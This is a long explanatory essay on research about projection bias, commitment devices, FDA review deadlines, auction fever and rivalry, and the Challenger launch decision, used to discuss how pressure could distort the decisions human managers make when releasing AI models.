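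The study *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* is no longer reliable evidence about the effect of deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated it in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), of the blog Data Colada, then examined the original data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. Among other oddities, 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of the three documents. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the original paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

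Wertenbroch, who asked for the retraction and says he never had the data, argues that whether people want commitment is a separate question from whether it works. He considers the demand fairly robust, and the replication also found people who wanted costly deadlines. But wanting deadlines is weak evidence that they help. In an earlier field experiment, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) found that students were keen to set themselves deadlines but did not complete more tasks as a result. The students partly misjudged their own self-control and set the deadlines badly.

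The clearest case of a rule that was too weak is a savings account that a bank in the Philippines offered to low-income clients, described in Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020). Clients agreed to pay in regular installments and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55 percent of those who took it up defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data best support the explanation that clients had set their penalties too low to keep themselves saving. Someone who expects a temptation of 6 will think a penalty of 7 is enough, but it will fail if the temptation turns out to be 10.

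Wanting a commitment device may not be a sign of insight. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera and colleagues offered 1,292 gym members contracts, some penalizing them for going too seldom and others for going too often. Roughly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which makes little sense for someone with a settled view of their own weakness. Much of the demand seems to have been noise, such as confusion or a general willingness to say yes. Fewer people wanted the contracts after receiving information that made them more aware of their self-control problems. The contracts to go more did increase exercise, so a device can change behavior even when the people choosing it don't understand themselves well.

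Some people make the opposite mistake and bind themselves too tightly. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2019) gave participants a tedious task with the option of surfing the internet, and asked what they would pay to have the option removed. They found that participants wanted more commitment than the temptation justified. A company could likewise adopt a rule so strict that it blocks good decisions its managers could have handled. So although projection bias would lead people to write rules that are too weak, a particular rule may be too strict, and a request for the rule doesn't show whether it is too weak or too strict.

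### From hunger to professional judgment

Most of this evidence concerns hunger, sleepiness, craving and cold. These bodily drives come and go quickly, and experimenters can induce them easily, for example by having people skip a meal. The pressure to release an AI model is not a bodily drive, and a firm has procedures and colleagues that a person choosing a snack alone does not.

In a study of curiosity by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto, described in the 2000 version of the projection-bias paper, people chose between a candy bar and the answers to a geography quiz. Those who chose before attempting the questions were more likely to take the candy, apparently because they didn't foresee how much they would want the answers once they had tried. Researchers with a nearly finished model may feel a similar curiosity about what it can do.

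People also underestimate how much owning something will make them value it. Loewenstein and Adler showed students a coffee mug and asked what price they would want for it if it were theirs. At Carnegie Mellon University, the average guess was $3.73, but when the same students were given the mug a little later, their average price rose to $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the average rose from $3.27 to $4.56. The students made this mistake even though nobody was tired or short of time, and people who write a release rule before they have anything to release could easily make the same one. However, the groups were small (14 and 22 students) and the stakes were a few dollars.

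Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict how they would feel after winning or losing tenure, and compared their forecasts with reports from people who had been through the decision. The professors predicted the immediate effect fairly accurately but overestimated how long it would last. Managers who dread losing their lead to a rival might similarly overestimate how long the loss would hurt them. However, the tenure study measured happiness, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn that people in different circumstances may use a happiness scale differently.

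The closest workplace evidence comes from *Self-Control at Work* (2015), in which Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied full-time data-entry workers in India for about a year. Workers could set themselves a daily target, but they earned less than usual if they missed it and nothing extra if they met it. They still accepted such targets about a third of the time, and output rose when they had the option. These workers were doing a familiar task and could learn each day how much pressure they needed to avoid slacking. Managers who release a major AI model a few times a year get far less practice, and may not find out for months whether a decision was bad.

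## What time pressure, stress and deadlines do to decisions

The pressured manager's bias of 4 in the launch example was made up. How much real pressure distorts judgment has to be measured, and it depends on the kind of pressure. Psychologists mostly study people who have a few seconds to choose or who have just been through something unpleasant, whereas a company preparing a release has a deadline weeks or months away. The best evidence on deadlines like that comes from drug regulators, who must decide on a medicine by a known date and may learn only years later whether it was safe.

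### A few seconds to choose

In *Tempus Fugit*, Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles with and without a tight time limit. The limit did not change how much risk people took when they could only win money, but it made them more cautious when they could only lose it. In *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, Michael Kirchler and colleagues (2017) tested more than 1,700 people in three countries. Those who had to answer within seven seconds took more risk over losses than those who had to wait, and somewhat less over gains. The two studies therefore disagree about losses, which are presumably what a company afraid of falling behind a rival is thinking about.

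Waiting also made people's choices more consistent. But inconsistency doesn't explain why the manager in the example always leans towards release, because it would cause errors in both directions.

Speed seems to harm decisions less when people know the situation well. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually considered only one course of action, and that it was generally good enough. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, agreed that quick judgment deserves trust when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Drug reviewers and managers releasing AI models see fewer cases than fire commanders do, and they wait longer to find out what worked.

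### Acute stress

Laboratories typically stress volunteers by having them give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, 2016) combined 32 datasets, with 1,829 participants in total, on the decisions people make under such stress. Overall, stress made decisions riskier or less advantageous by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where chasing rewards was a losing strategy, and 0.01 in other tasks. An effect of 0.26 means that about 60 percent of stressed people do worse than the average unstressed person, compared with 50 percent if stress had no effect.

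Individual experiments on stress and risk-taking conflict. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* reviews earlier studies, including some in which stress made men bolder and women more careful, some in which it made men more careful, and some in which it changed nothing. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) tested 75 people, 55 of them under stress. Risk-taking over gains rose only in the 26 who had a strong hormonal response. Stress made no difference when the odds were unknown, as they largely are for a new AI model.

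Stressed people gambled more money in *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, but chose the risky option less often in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*. The researchers' explanation for the second result is that stressed people prefer the option that takes less thought, which in this task was the safe one because it always paid out. If they are right, the effect of stress on a launch depends on which option is easier. A team that has already booked the announcement may find it easier to go ahead than to stop, though a lottery experiment can't show whether that is true.

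Stress also affects the abilities that careful decisions rely on. The meta-analysis *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016) found that stress impairs working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of looking at a problem. But Shields (2016), who also led that meta-analysis, ran an experiment with colleagues in which stressed people did better than others on a set of everyday decision problems.

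These results support at most a small average bias, measured in people making low-stakes choices within about an hour of a stressful event. They are a better argument for waiting until the next day to decide than for committing to a rule years ahead.

### Drug approval under a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no fixed time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance, and twelve months (cut to ten in 1997) for the rest. If the agency fell short, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

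The limits clearly changed the timing of approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new system, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before 1993 show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve and moved to month ten when the limit did, so it is hard to attribute the peak to anything but the deadline.

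The claim that the bunched approvals were also worse is much more contested. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all other approvals. They found that 14 percent of the deadline drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

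The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter then acknowledged mistakes but stood by the conclusion and said the FDA's records also had errors. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected rates as 15 and 5 percent. The FDA published its own count and named the drugs in two lists, which can be combined by counting each drug only once.

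| Later safety problem | 88 deadline approvals | 226 other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal (FDA) | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning (FDA) | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either one (FDA lists combined) | 13 (15%) | 23 (10%) |
| Either one (Carpenter's corrected figures) | 15% | 5% |

The two sides agree almost exactly about the deadline drugs but disagree about the comparison group. Five percent of 226 is about 11 drugs, but the FDA's lists contain 23. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap if the count is 11, but could easily produce it if the count is 23. The FDA's tests found no significant difference in withdrawals (p = 0.19) or boxed warnings (p = 0.395).

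With so few cases, small decisions about counting matter. Two of the ten deadline entries with new warnings are forms of one antibiotic, Trovan, with the same approval and warning dates. The deadline group includes notorious failures such as the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin. But four of the six other withdrawals were drugs that had been through two or three rounds of review, so longer review did not guarantee safety.

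In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for deadline approvals, and the odds of withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The size of the withdrawal effect is very uncertain, because its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1.5 to 32.

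Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent after approvals near the deadline, according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. But they were 0.46 times as frequent after reviews that took less than 200 days as after longer ones, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). A fast review therefore does not seem to carry the same risk as one finished close to its deadline.

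Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs using an internal FDA database. How close a drug's approval came to its goal date did not predict later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). The researchers, who were FDA staff, concluded that reviewers probably could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, more time with the same data would not have helped. But the study included only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Downing's team counted 123 events because it included the FDA's safety communications, many of which concern less serious problems.

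A deadline may be worth having even if it does some harm. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and getting a drug about a year sooner would have mattered a great deal to some patients. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, a study with FDA co-authors, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the 1992 law. The deadlines may have done no harm, or the extra reviewers may have offset the harm.

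### The rush before the holidays

Regulators also hurry to approve drugs before dates that no law has set. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 drug approvals from the United States and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

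Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers want to finish pending work before a break. An official quota is an unlikely explanation, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

They then compared reports of adverse effects for drugs that treat the same disease and were approved in the same year. December approvals had about 20 percent more reports in both the United States and the European Union, although the American estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The increase was larger in years when December had a larger share of the year's approvals. A rise of nine percentage points in that share went with about 10 percent more reports for each December drug.

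Doctors, patients and manufacturers can all file these reports, so a safe drug that millions take may collect more than a dangerous one that few use. Cohen and colleagues adjusted the American figures for the number of prescriptions, and the December effect remained. They found no sign that December drugs were chemically more novel. Drugs whose normal review period would have ended in December had no more reports than others, so companies did not seem to be submitting their weakest drugs to get a lenient December review.

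One of their checks, on drugs American reviewers approved in the week before Lunar New Year, turned out less well. Reviewers have no reason to hurry then, and total reports for these drugs were not significantly higher, but reports of deaths and of other serious effects were significantly higher, by an estimated two-thirds. For drugs approved just before Thanksgiving, total reports more than doubled, which seems too large an effect for a few days of haste. A single week contains few approvals, so a few heavily reported drugs may be distorting both results. The December and month-end findings rest on many more drugs and deserve more confidence.

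Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports per drug, treat 20 percent of the reports as excess, and take 7.6 percent of the excess reports to be deaths. This calculation assumes that the drug caused every reported death and that a calmer review would have prevented the excess. They add that laxer review might do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious, but there would still be no reason to relax the standard only in December.

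### What changes as the date approaches

If approvals near a deadline really are worse, the reviewers may have checked less, heard fewer objections, or accepted a weaker case than they would have earlier. Each problem would call for a different rule. A company could deal with missed checks by listing tests it must finish before release, and with unheard objections by giving somebody outside the product team a veto. If reviewers are accepting weaker cases, it needs to write down its threshold for approval in advance.

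Some direct evidence points to less checking. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time for review and debate, and the inspectors described a rush to finish drug labels at the end. The label gives the dose, the approved uses and the warnings, so a hurried reviewer can approve a good drug with bad instructions. Such mistakes would help explain the later boxed warnings. The lower estimate of lives lost also assumes that the labels were at fault and that the same drugs would have been approved anyway.

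The evidence on dissent is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues found that outside advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs once the agency had deadlines. Among drugs approved under deadlines, those approved at the last minute also seemed less likely to have gone to a committee, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. These committees are one place where disagreement gets a public hearing, but their absence is little evidence of whether anyone inside the agency objected and was ignored.

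To tell whether the standard drops, researchers would need to know when regulators rejected drugs. The FDA approves roughly 60 percent of new applications. If it makes more decisions in December but still approves 60 percent, its standard may not have changed, whereas a rise to 75 percent among equally good applications would mean the standard had dropped. Neither Carpenter's team nor Cohen's had the dates of rejections, so they could not make this comparison.

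Another possible explanation is that reviewers may finish the easy cases early, leaving the doubtful drugs to reach the deadline and cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. The good record of reviews shorter than 200 days fits this explanation. Statistical adjustments can allow for the disease and the novelty of the drug, but not for doubts that a reviewer developed while reading the file. A drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar, so the December results make it more likely that haste causes some of the problems, though not that its effect is as large as Carpenter's odds ratios suggest.

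The FDA can also meet its deadline by declining approval, which often returns the work to the company. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because everyone can count approvals, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. An AI company can meet a launch date only by launching, so its deadline probably creates more pressure to approve than the FDA's does.

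The FDA's deadlines were themselves a form of precommitment, because Congress had decided in advance how long a review should take. Anyone could see whether the agency met a deadline, but it was harder to see whether the review had been careful. A company that fixes both a launch date and a vague safety standard may keep the date and reinterpret the standard.

Cohen and colleagues propose capping each month's drug approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. They also propose a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a break get one more review afterwards. For an AI company, this would mean approving a model in launch week and reviewing the same evidence again before releasing it. Many reversals without new data would suggest that launch pressure had distorted the first decisions, but a low number would be harder to interpret, because people dislike admitting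 they were wrong a week ago.

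## How rivalry raises risk-taking

AI developers have rivals as well as launch dates, whereas the FDA's reviewers had a deadline but were not racing another agency to approve the same drug. People may take more risk when trying to beat someone. Much of the research on this comes from auctions, where it is fairly easy to see when somebody has paid too much.

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, proposed that "auction fever" comes from competitive arousal, the excitement produced by rivalry, time pressure or an audience, which makes winning a goal in itself. In their model, a bidder sets a limit on what she will pay before the sale. During the sale, an opponent, a few seconds to respond and perhaps an audience raise her arousal. She then thinks less about the price and more about winning, and bids past her limit. Ku (2000), in *Auctions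 and Auction Fever*, an early version of the model, expected this to happen to both beginners and regulars. Arousal makes people fall back on well-practiced responses, so a regular bids again, and it keeps a beginner from thinking the situation through.

One source of the model was a sale of fiberglass cows that had been displayed as public art on the streets of Chicago in 1999. The 65 cows in the live auction had an average estimate of $4,081 and sold for an average of $32,300. These prices prove little by themselves, because the money went to charity and nobody could be sure what a cow was worth. Cases where bidders exceeded their own stated limits are more informative. Strategic bidders might do this after learning from other people's bids. If bidders were instead reluctant to waste the effort they had already put in, those who had spent longest in the auction should have been the most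 likely to exceed their limits. Ku reports that Malhotra and Murnighan found little support for the strategic explanation and some for the wasted-effort explanation. Bidders mostly exceeded their limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained, as competitive arousal would predict.

Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants with a preset limit were told that a competitor had bid $150 and that they faced either one other bidder or eight. Those facing one opponent felt more excited and anxious, and were far more likely to exceed their limit. If they had been learning from other bidders, they should have gone higher against eight, because more remaining bidders suggest that the item is valuable. Emotion may not explain the whole difference, however. One more bid is more likely to win against one opponent than against eight, so someone whose limit was only a rough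 guess might reasonably try it.

Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, measured online bidders' motives during live auctions. Bidders most wanted to win, even when winning was costly and brought no strategic benefit, when they faced both rivalry and time pressure. He also ran a field experiment that varied the text of email alerts. Adam, Ku and Lux (2019), in *Auction Fever*, summarize his result as showing that rivalry and time pressure increased the desire to win, which in turn increased bidding.

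### Excitement or a bad estimate

In 2006 Boston Scientific outbid Johnson & Johnson for Guidant, a maker of medical devices. According to Hafenbrädl and Woike's *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, it paid so much that its share price fell by almost a third. The excitement of a bidding war may lead companies to overpay, but calm bidders can overpay too. When several companies estimate what a business is worth, each with some error, the one with the highest estimate will usually win, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. A company can also bid high based on a sound estimate of what winning is worth, as when it wants to keep a competitor from getting the business. For similar reasons, a bank may match a competitor's loose terms to keep its borrowers, and a developer may hurry because its rival gains from any delay.

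The winner's curse depends on uncertainty about the prize's value, so it can't explain overpaying for something with a known value. Adam and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 41.1 percent of eBay auctions for Amazon gift certificates ended above face value. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* covers more than 2,000 auctions of cash, which brought in an average of 204 percent of the amount on offer. People in a penny auction pay a fee for every bid, whether or not they win, so the total paid can exceed the prize even when the winner makes a profit. They may also keep bidding because they don't want to waste the fees they have already paid, rather than because they are excited.

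To show that arousal matters, researchers have to measure it or change it. In *Auction Fever!*, Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) took physiological measurements in two laboratory experiments and found that competition and time pressure raised both arousal and bids. Time pressure could also have raised bids in other ways, for example by leaving people less time to work out a price.

In the 2019 study, Adam and colleagues dealt with this by exciting some participants before the auction. Half spent ten minutes matching symbols against the clock, with energetic music and prizes for the best performers. The others did an easier version at a slower pace, with spa music and no competition. Everyone then made secret bids for two jars of coins, worth €2.37 and €11.85. Among the 118 students with usable heart recordings, the first group was more aroused and bid about half a standard deviation more.

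Both groups bid for the same jars and nobody saw anyone else's bid, so neither the winner's curse nor the value of winning explains this difference. A second experiment raised arousal without competition by having students choose to write an essay against their own opinion on tuition fees, and their bids rose too. In a third, people were unaware that arousal from outside the auction affected their bidding. If that is generally true, managers can't rely on noticing the effect in themselves. But higher bids are not necessarily bad ones, and the rise in the winning price in the first experiment fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

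The amounts were also small, and people seem to take more care when more money is involved. *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever* (McCarter and Winn, 2019) replicated two field studies, on gift cards and consumer products, and added a laboratory experiment. In all three, people were less likely to overbid as the stakes rose. That is a reason to expect less auction fever in a decision worth billions of dollars. However, these bidders risked their own money, while a company that releases a dangerous AI model puts other people at risk as well.

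### A history with one opponent

Psychologists also use "rivalry" more narrowly, to mean a relationship with a particular opponent that makes winning matter more than the prize justifies. It tends to develop between competitors who are similar and evenly matched and who compete repeatedly, which fairly describes the leading AI developers.

*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) looks for the effects of rivalry in nine seasons of the National Football League, the top American football competition. A team has four attempts, or "downs", to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either for points or to push the opponent back. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over in a better position. After a touchdown, a team can similarly take an easy kick for one point or attempt a harder play for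 two.

| Risky choice | Against other teams | Against a top-ten rival |
|---|---|---|
| Going for it on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% |
| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% |

These estimates draw on 35,870 fourth downs and 11,076 decisions after touchdowns, and account for the score, time left, team strength and other circumstances. Rivalry was associated with less than one extra gamble per hundred fourth downs and about two per hundred touchdowns. The effect is statistically significant only when the analysis adjusts for differences between teams and seasons.

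The figures also don't show that coaches' judgment was worse against rivals. Two-point attempts succeeded 46 percent of the time, earning 0.91 points on average compared with 0.99 for the kick, so a few more attempts would lower a team's expected score very little.

The laboratory follow-up found a larger effect. To and colleagues recruited University of Arizona students who felt strongly about their university and its rival, Arizona State. Each student played a card game against an actor wearing a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, toward which Arizona fans feel little rivalry. Beforehand, the student spent five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities. Each round had 32 face-down cards. Thirty earned ten points each, and the other two wiped out the round's score. Players could stop whenever they liked, and the player with the higher total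 won a dollar.

Over four rounds, the 68 students facing an Arizona State fan turned over an average of 81 cards, compared with 69 for those facing a Colorado fan. The difference is 0.68 standard deviations, so about three quarters of the first group took more risk than the average member of the second.

Here the extra risk does look like a mistake. Given the odds the students were told, stopping after 10 or 11 cards earns the best average score, about 47 points a round. Stopping after 17, the average against Colorado, earns about 36 points, and stopping after 20, the average against Arizona State, earns about 27. Trying to beat an opponent can justify some additional risk, but the students had an opponent in both cases. They may also have learned during the game to take more risks, because the experimenters had rigged most rounds so that the bad cards came almost at the end.

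The students' heart rates rose by about eight beats a minute against the rival and three against the other opponent. To and colleagues conclude that arousal and a stronger focus on gains each explain part of the additional risk-taking. But they measured heart rate partly during the game, and turning over another risky card could itself make a player's heart beat faster.

In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson had 115 people play the same type of card game, some competing and some not. Competition raised arousal but had no overall effect on risk-taking, which is another reason to doubt that arousal alone is enough to increase it. This is compatible with the Arizona result if a history with the opponent matters more than competition itself, since the Arizona students were competing in both conditions.

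Gavin Kilduff, a co-author of the football study, had earlier led research on whether rivalry makes people less ethical. In 2,788 matches in Italy's top soccer league, referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards when two teams from the same city met, compared with 4.25 in other matches. Stricter refereeing may explain the difference, but experiments also linked rivalry to less ethical behavior. In one, which had only 65 usable participants, Ohio State University students could earn an extra 40 cents by lying to a supposed student at another university. Half lied when told the other student was from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, compared with 12 percent when told the student was from Berkeley or Virginia.

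In another experiment, 88 people played a car dealer selling equipment who already had an offer of $25,000. When the buyer was an old rival, 56 percent misled him about that offer, compared with 33 percent when he was a newer competitor. Both groups told outright lies about the amount at similar rates. The difference came mostly from vaguer deception, such as calling a poor offer "very strong". A company that only checked the figures in a safety report would miss this kind of exaggeration.

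### How often people keep their limits

A bidder who sets a maximum price before a sale makes a small precommitment. To and colleagues suggest that deciding ahead might weaken the effect of rivalry, though they did not test this. Before the day begins, for instance, traders could set a limit on how much they will invest.

Hafenbrädl and Woike tested limits of this kind in a "dollar auction", where the highest bidder wins a sum of money but the runner-up must also pay their bid. They first ran it without limits. In six of seven groups of four students, someone bid more than 10 Swiss francs to win 10. The same happened in four of seven groups of experienced managers.

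Other students then chose a limit before the auction. The limit stayed on the screen and turned red with a warning if they passed it, but they could keep bidding. Of 28 students, 11 (39 percent) went past their limit, and one auction reached 111 francs. In two online versions, with a prize of 50 cents and a computer as the opponent, 73 and 61 percent of people broke their limits. The second version had 1,001 participants across all its conditions. Those who set limits made an average highest bid of 43 cents, compared with 42 cents for those who didn't, so the limits seem to have made no difference.

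Hafenbrädl and Woike blame a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people set their limits while calm and didn't foresee how they would feel during the bidding. Some participants agreed, including one who wrote that rising excitement "made me lose my sense of the game". But the rules also give a calm person a reason to continue. Suppose she has bid 48 cents and her opponent has bid 50. If she stops, she loses 48 cents. If she bids 52 and the opponent quits, she loses only 2. If the opponent bids again and she then stops, she loses 52. So bidding again is worthwhile if there is more than an 8 percent chance that the opponent will quit. She can make the same calculation after every bid and end up bidding far more than she would have agreed to at the start.

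The auction's rules probably matter a lot. When other groups of four students competed for 10 francs in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, just two people bid above 10 francs, and neither by more than half a franc. These students also had opponents and a clock, so rivalry and time pressure were not enough to produce large losses. The share of broken limits in the dollar auction is good evidence that people often abandon a limit nobody enforces, but it can't show how often they did so because of excitement.

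Showing people what had happened to others worked better than asking them to choose a limit. After students saw the results of the first seven groups, only one group in seven bid more than 10 francs for the prize. In the larger online experiment, similar information lowered the average highest bid from 42 cents to 34. Playing the game once also helped both students and managers. Companies could learn from one another's bad launches in the same way if they were willing to publish accounts of them.

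None of the limits in these experiments was binding. The students, for example, could see the red warning and bid anyway. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework is in much the same position.

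## The Challenger launch decision: go fever or slow erosion

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets had advised NASA not to launch in the cold, but the company's managers reversed that advice. People often cite the launch as an example of go fever, a team's urge to launch despite warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to the erosion of a standard over several years.

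Go fever and slow erosion call for different kinds of precommitment. NASA had written safety requirements, and formal procedures for waiving them, long before the launch decision, so the case tests rules as well as judgment. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the decision from NASA's documents and sworn testimony.

### The seals

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments in Utah. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and a layer of putty shielded them from hot gas. The Commission traced the accident to the seals in a joint near the bottom of the right booster.

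The designers had expected the pressure at ignition to close the gap the O-rings had to fill, but a test in 1977 showed that the pressure opened it. The primary ring therefore had to move into place almost at once, and the backup could lose contact with the metal. By 1985 Thiokol expected the backup to seal reliably only for about the first sixth of a second after ignition.

Cold made this harder, because cold rubber springs back slowly. In bench tests that year, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, while one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

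Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the rings. But the Commission's flight table lists damage or traces of heat on the seals, including those in the boosters' nozzle joints, on 12 of the 15 missions from February 1984 onward. The worst leak of gas past a primary ring between segments came in January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, when the rings were at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the joint, found that the grease behind the ring had turned black.

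### The evening of 27 January

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled for the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. When NASA's managers met at 2 p.m., they discussed what the cold might do to drains and emergency showers, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. In Utah, Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast and asked for a telephone conference. At 5:45 p.m. they said they thought the launch should wait until at least noon.

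A larger conference began at 8:45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold would make the rings slower to seal. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

Two managers from NASA's Marshall center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected when Thiokol, the contractor, advised against launching. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against its advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, argued that Thiokol's data did not change the existing case for flying. Someone also pointed out that gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F.

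Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. one of them read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

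The people with the authority to stop the launch heard none of this. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 p.m., but only to warn him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. Mulloy thought the question of the seals belonged at his own level and had been settled. Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center.

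The engineers might have won the argument with a better analysis. The managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which heat had affected the seals between segments, and saw no pattern. Across all 24 flights, according to the Commission, the seals were affected on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected would have been less than 1 in 200.

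NASA had also raised the pressure of a leak test on these joints in early 1984, which probably caused some of the damage by blowing holes in the putty. All four cold flights came after that change, but so did 11 warmer ones. All four cold flights were affected, compared with only two of the warmer ones. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 90 times.

### The case for pressure

The Commission emphasized the flight schedule. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine flights of 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment, yet it had scheduled 15 for 1986. Some contract employees at the launch site were working 72 hours a week. The Commission said fatigue contributed to a serious incident on 6 January, during an attempt to launch the previous mission. It found no evidence for rumors that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch of Challenger.

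A demanding schedule can't explain by itself why this decision went wrong, because it also applied to launches that NASA postponed. NASA had called off this one only that afternoon because of wind. The better evidence for pressure is how quickly Thiokol changed its mind. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when they normally had to prove it safe. Lund agreed:

> "I should have detected that, but I did not"

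Lund said he realized only several days later that the roles had switched. This delay looks like a sign of a hot state. But he changed his mind after the explosion, so we can't tell what he would have thought after a few quiet days without an accident. He and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as unemotional, and Hardy said the conference resembled many earlier ones. Some writers have called the decision groupthink, in which a group suppresses doubts to preserve agreement, but two engineers had voiced their doubts repeatedly.

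Thiokol's managers may also have given way for a calculated business reason. The Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". But the desire to keep NASA's business did not always favor launching. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals soon.

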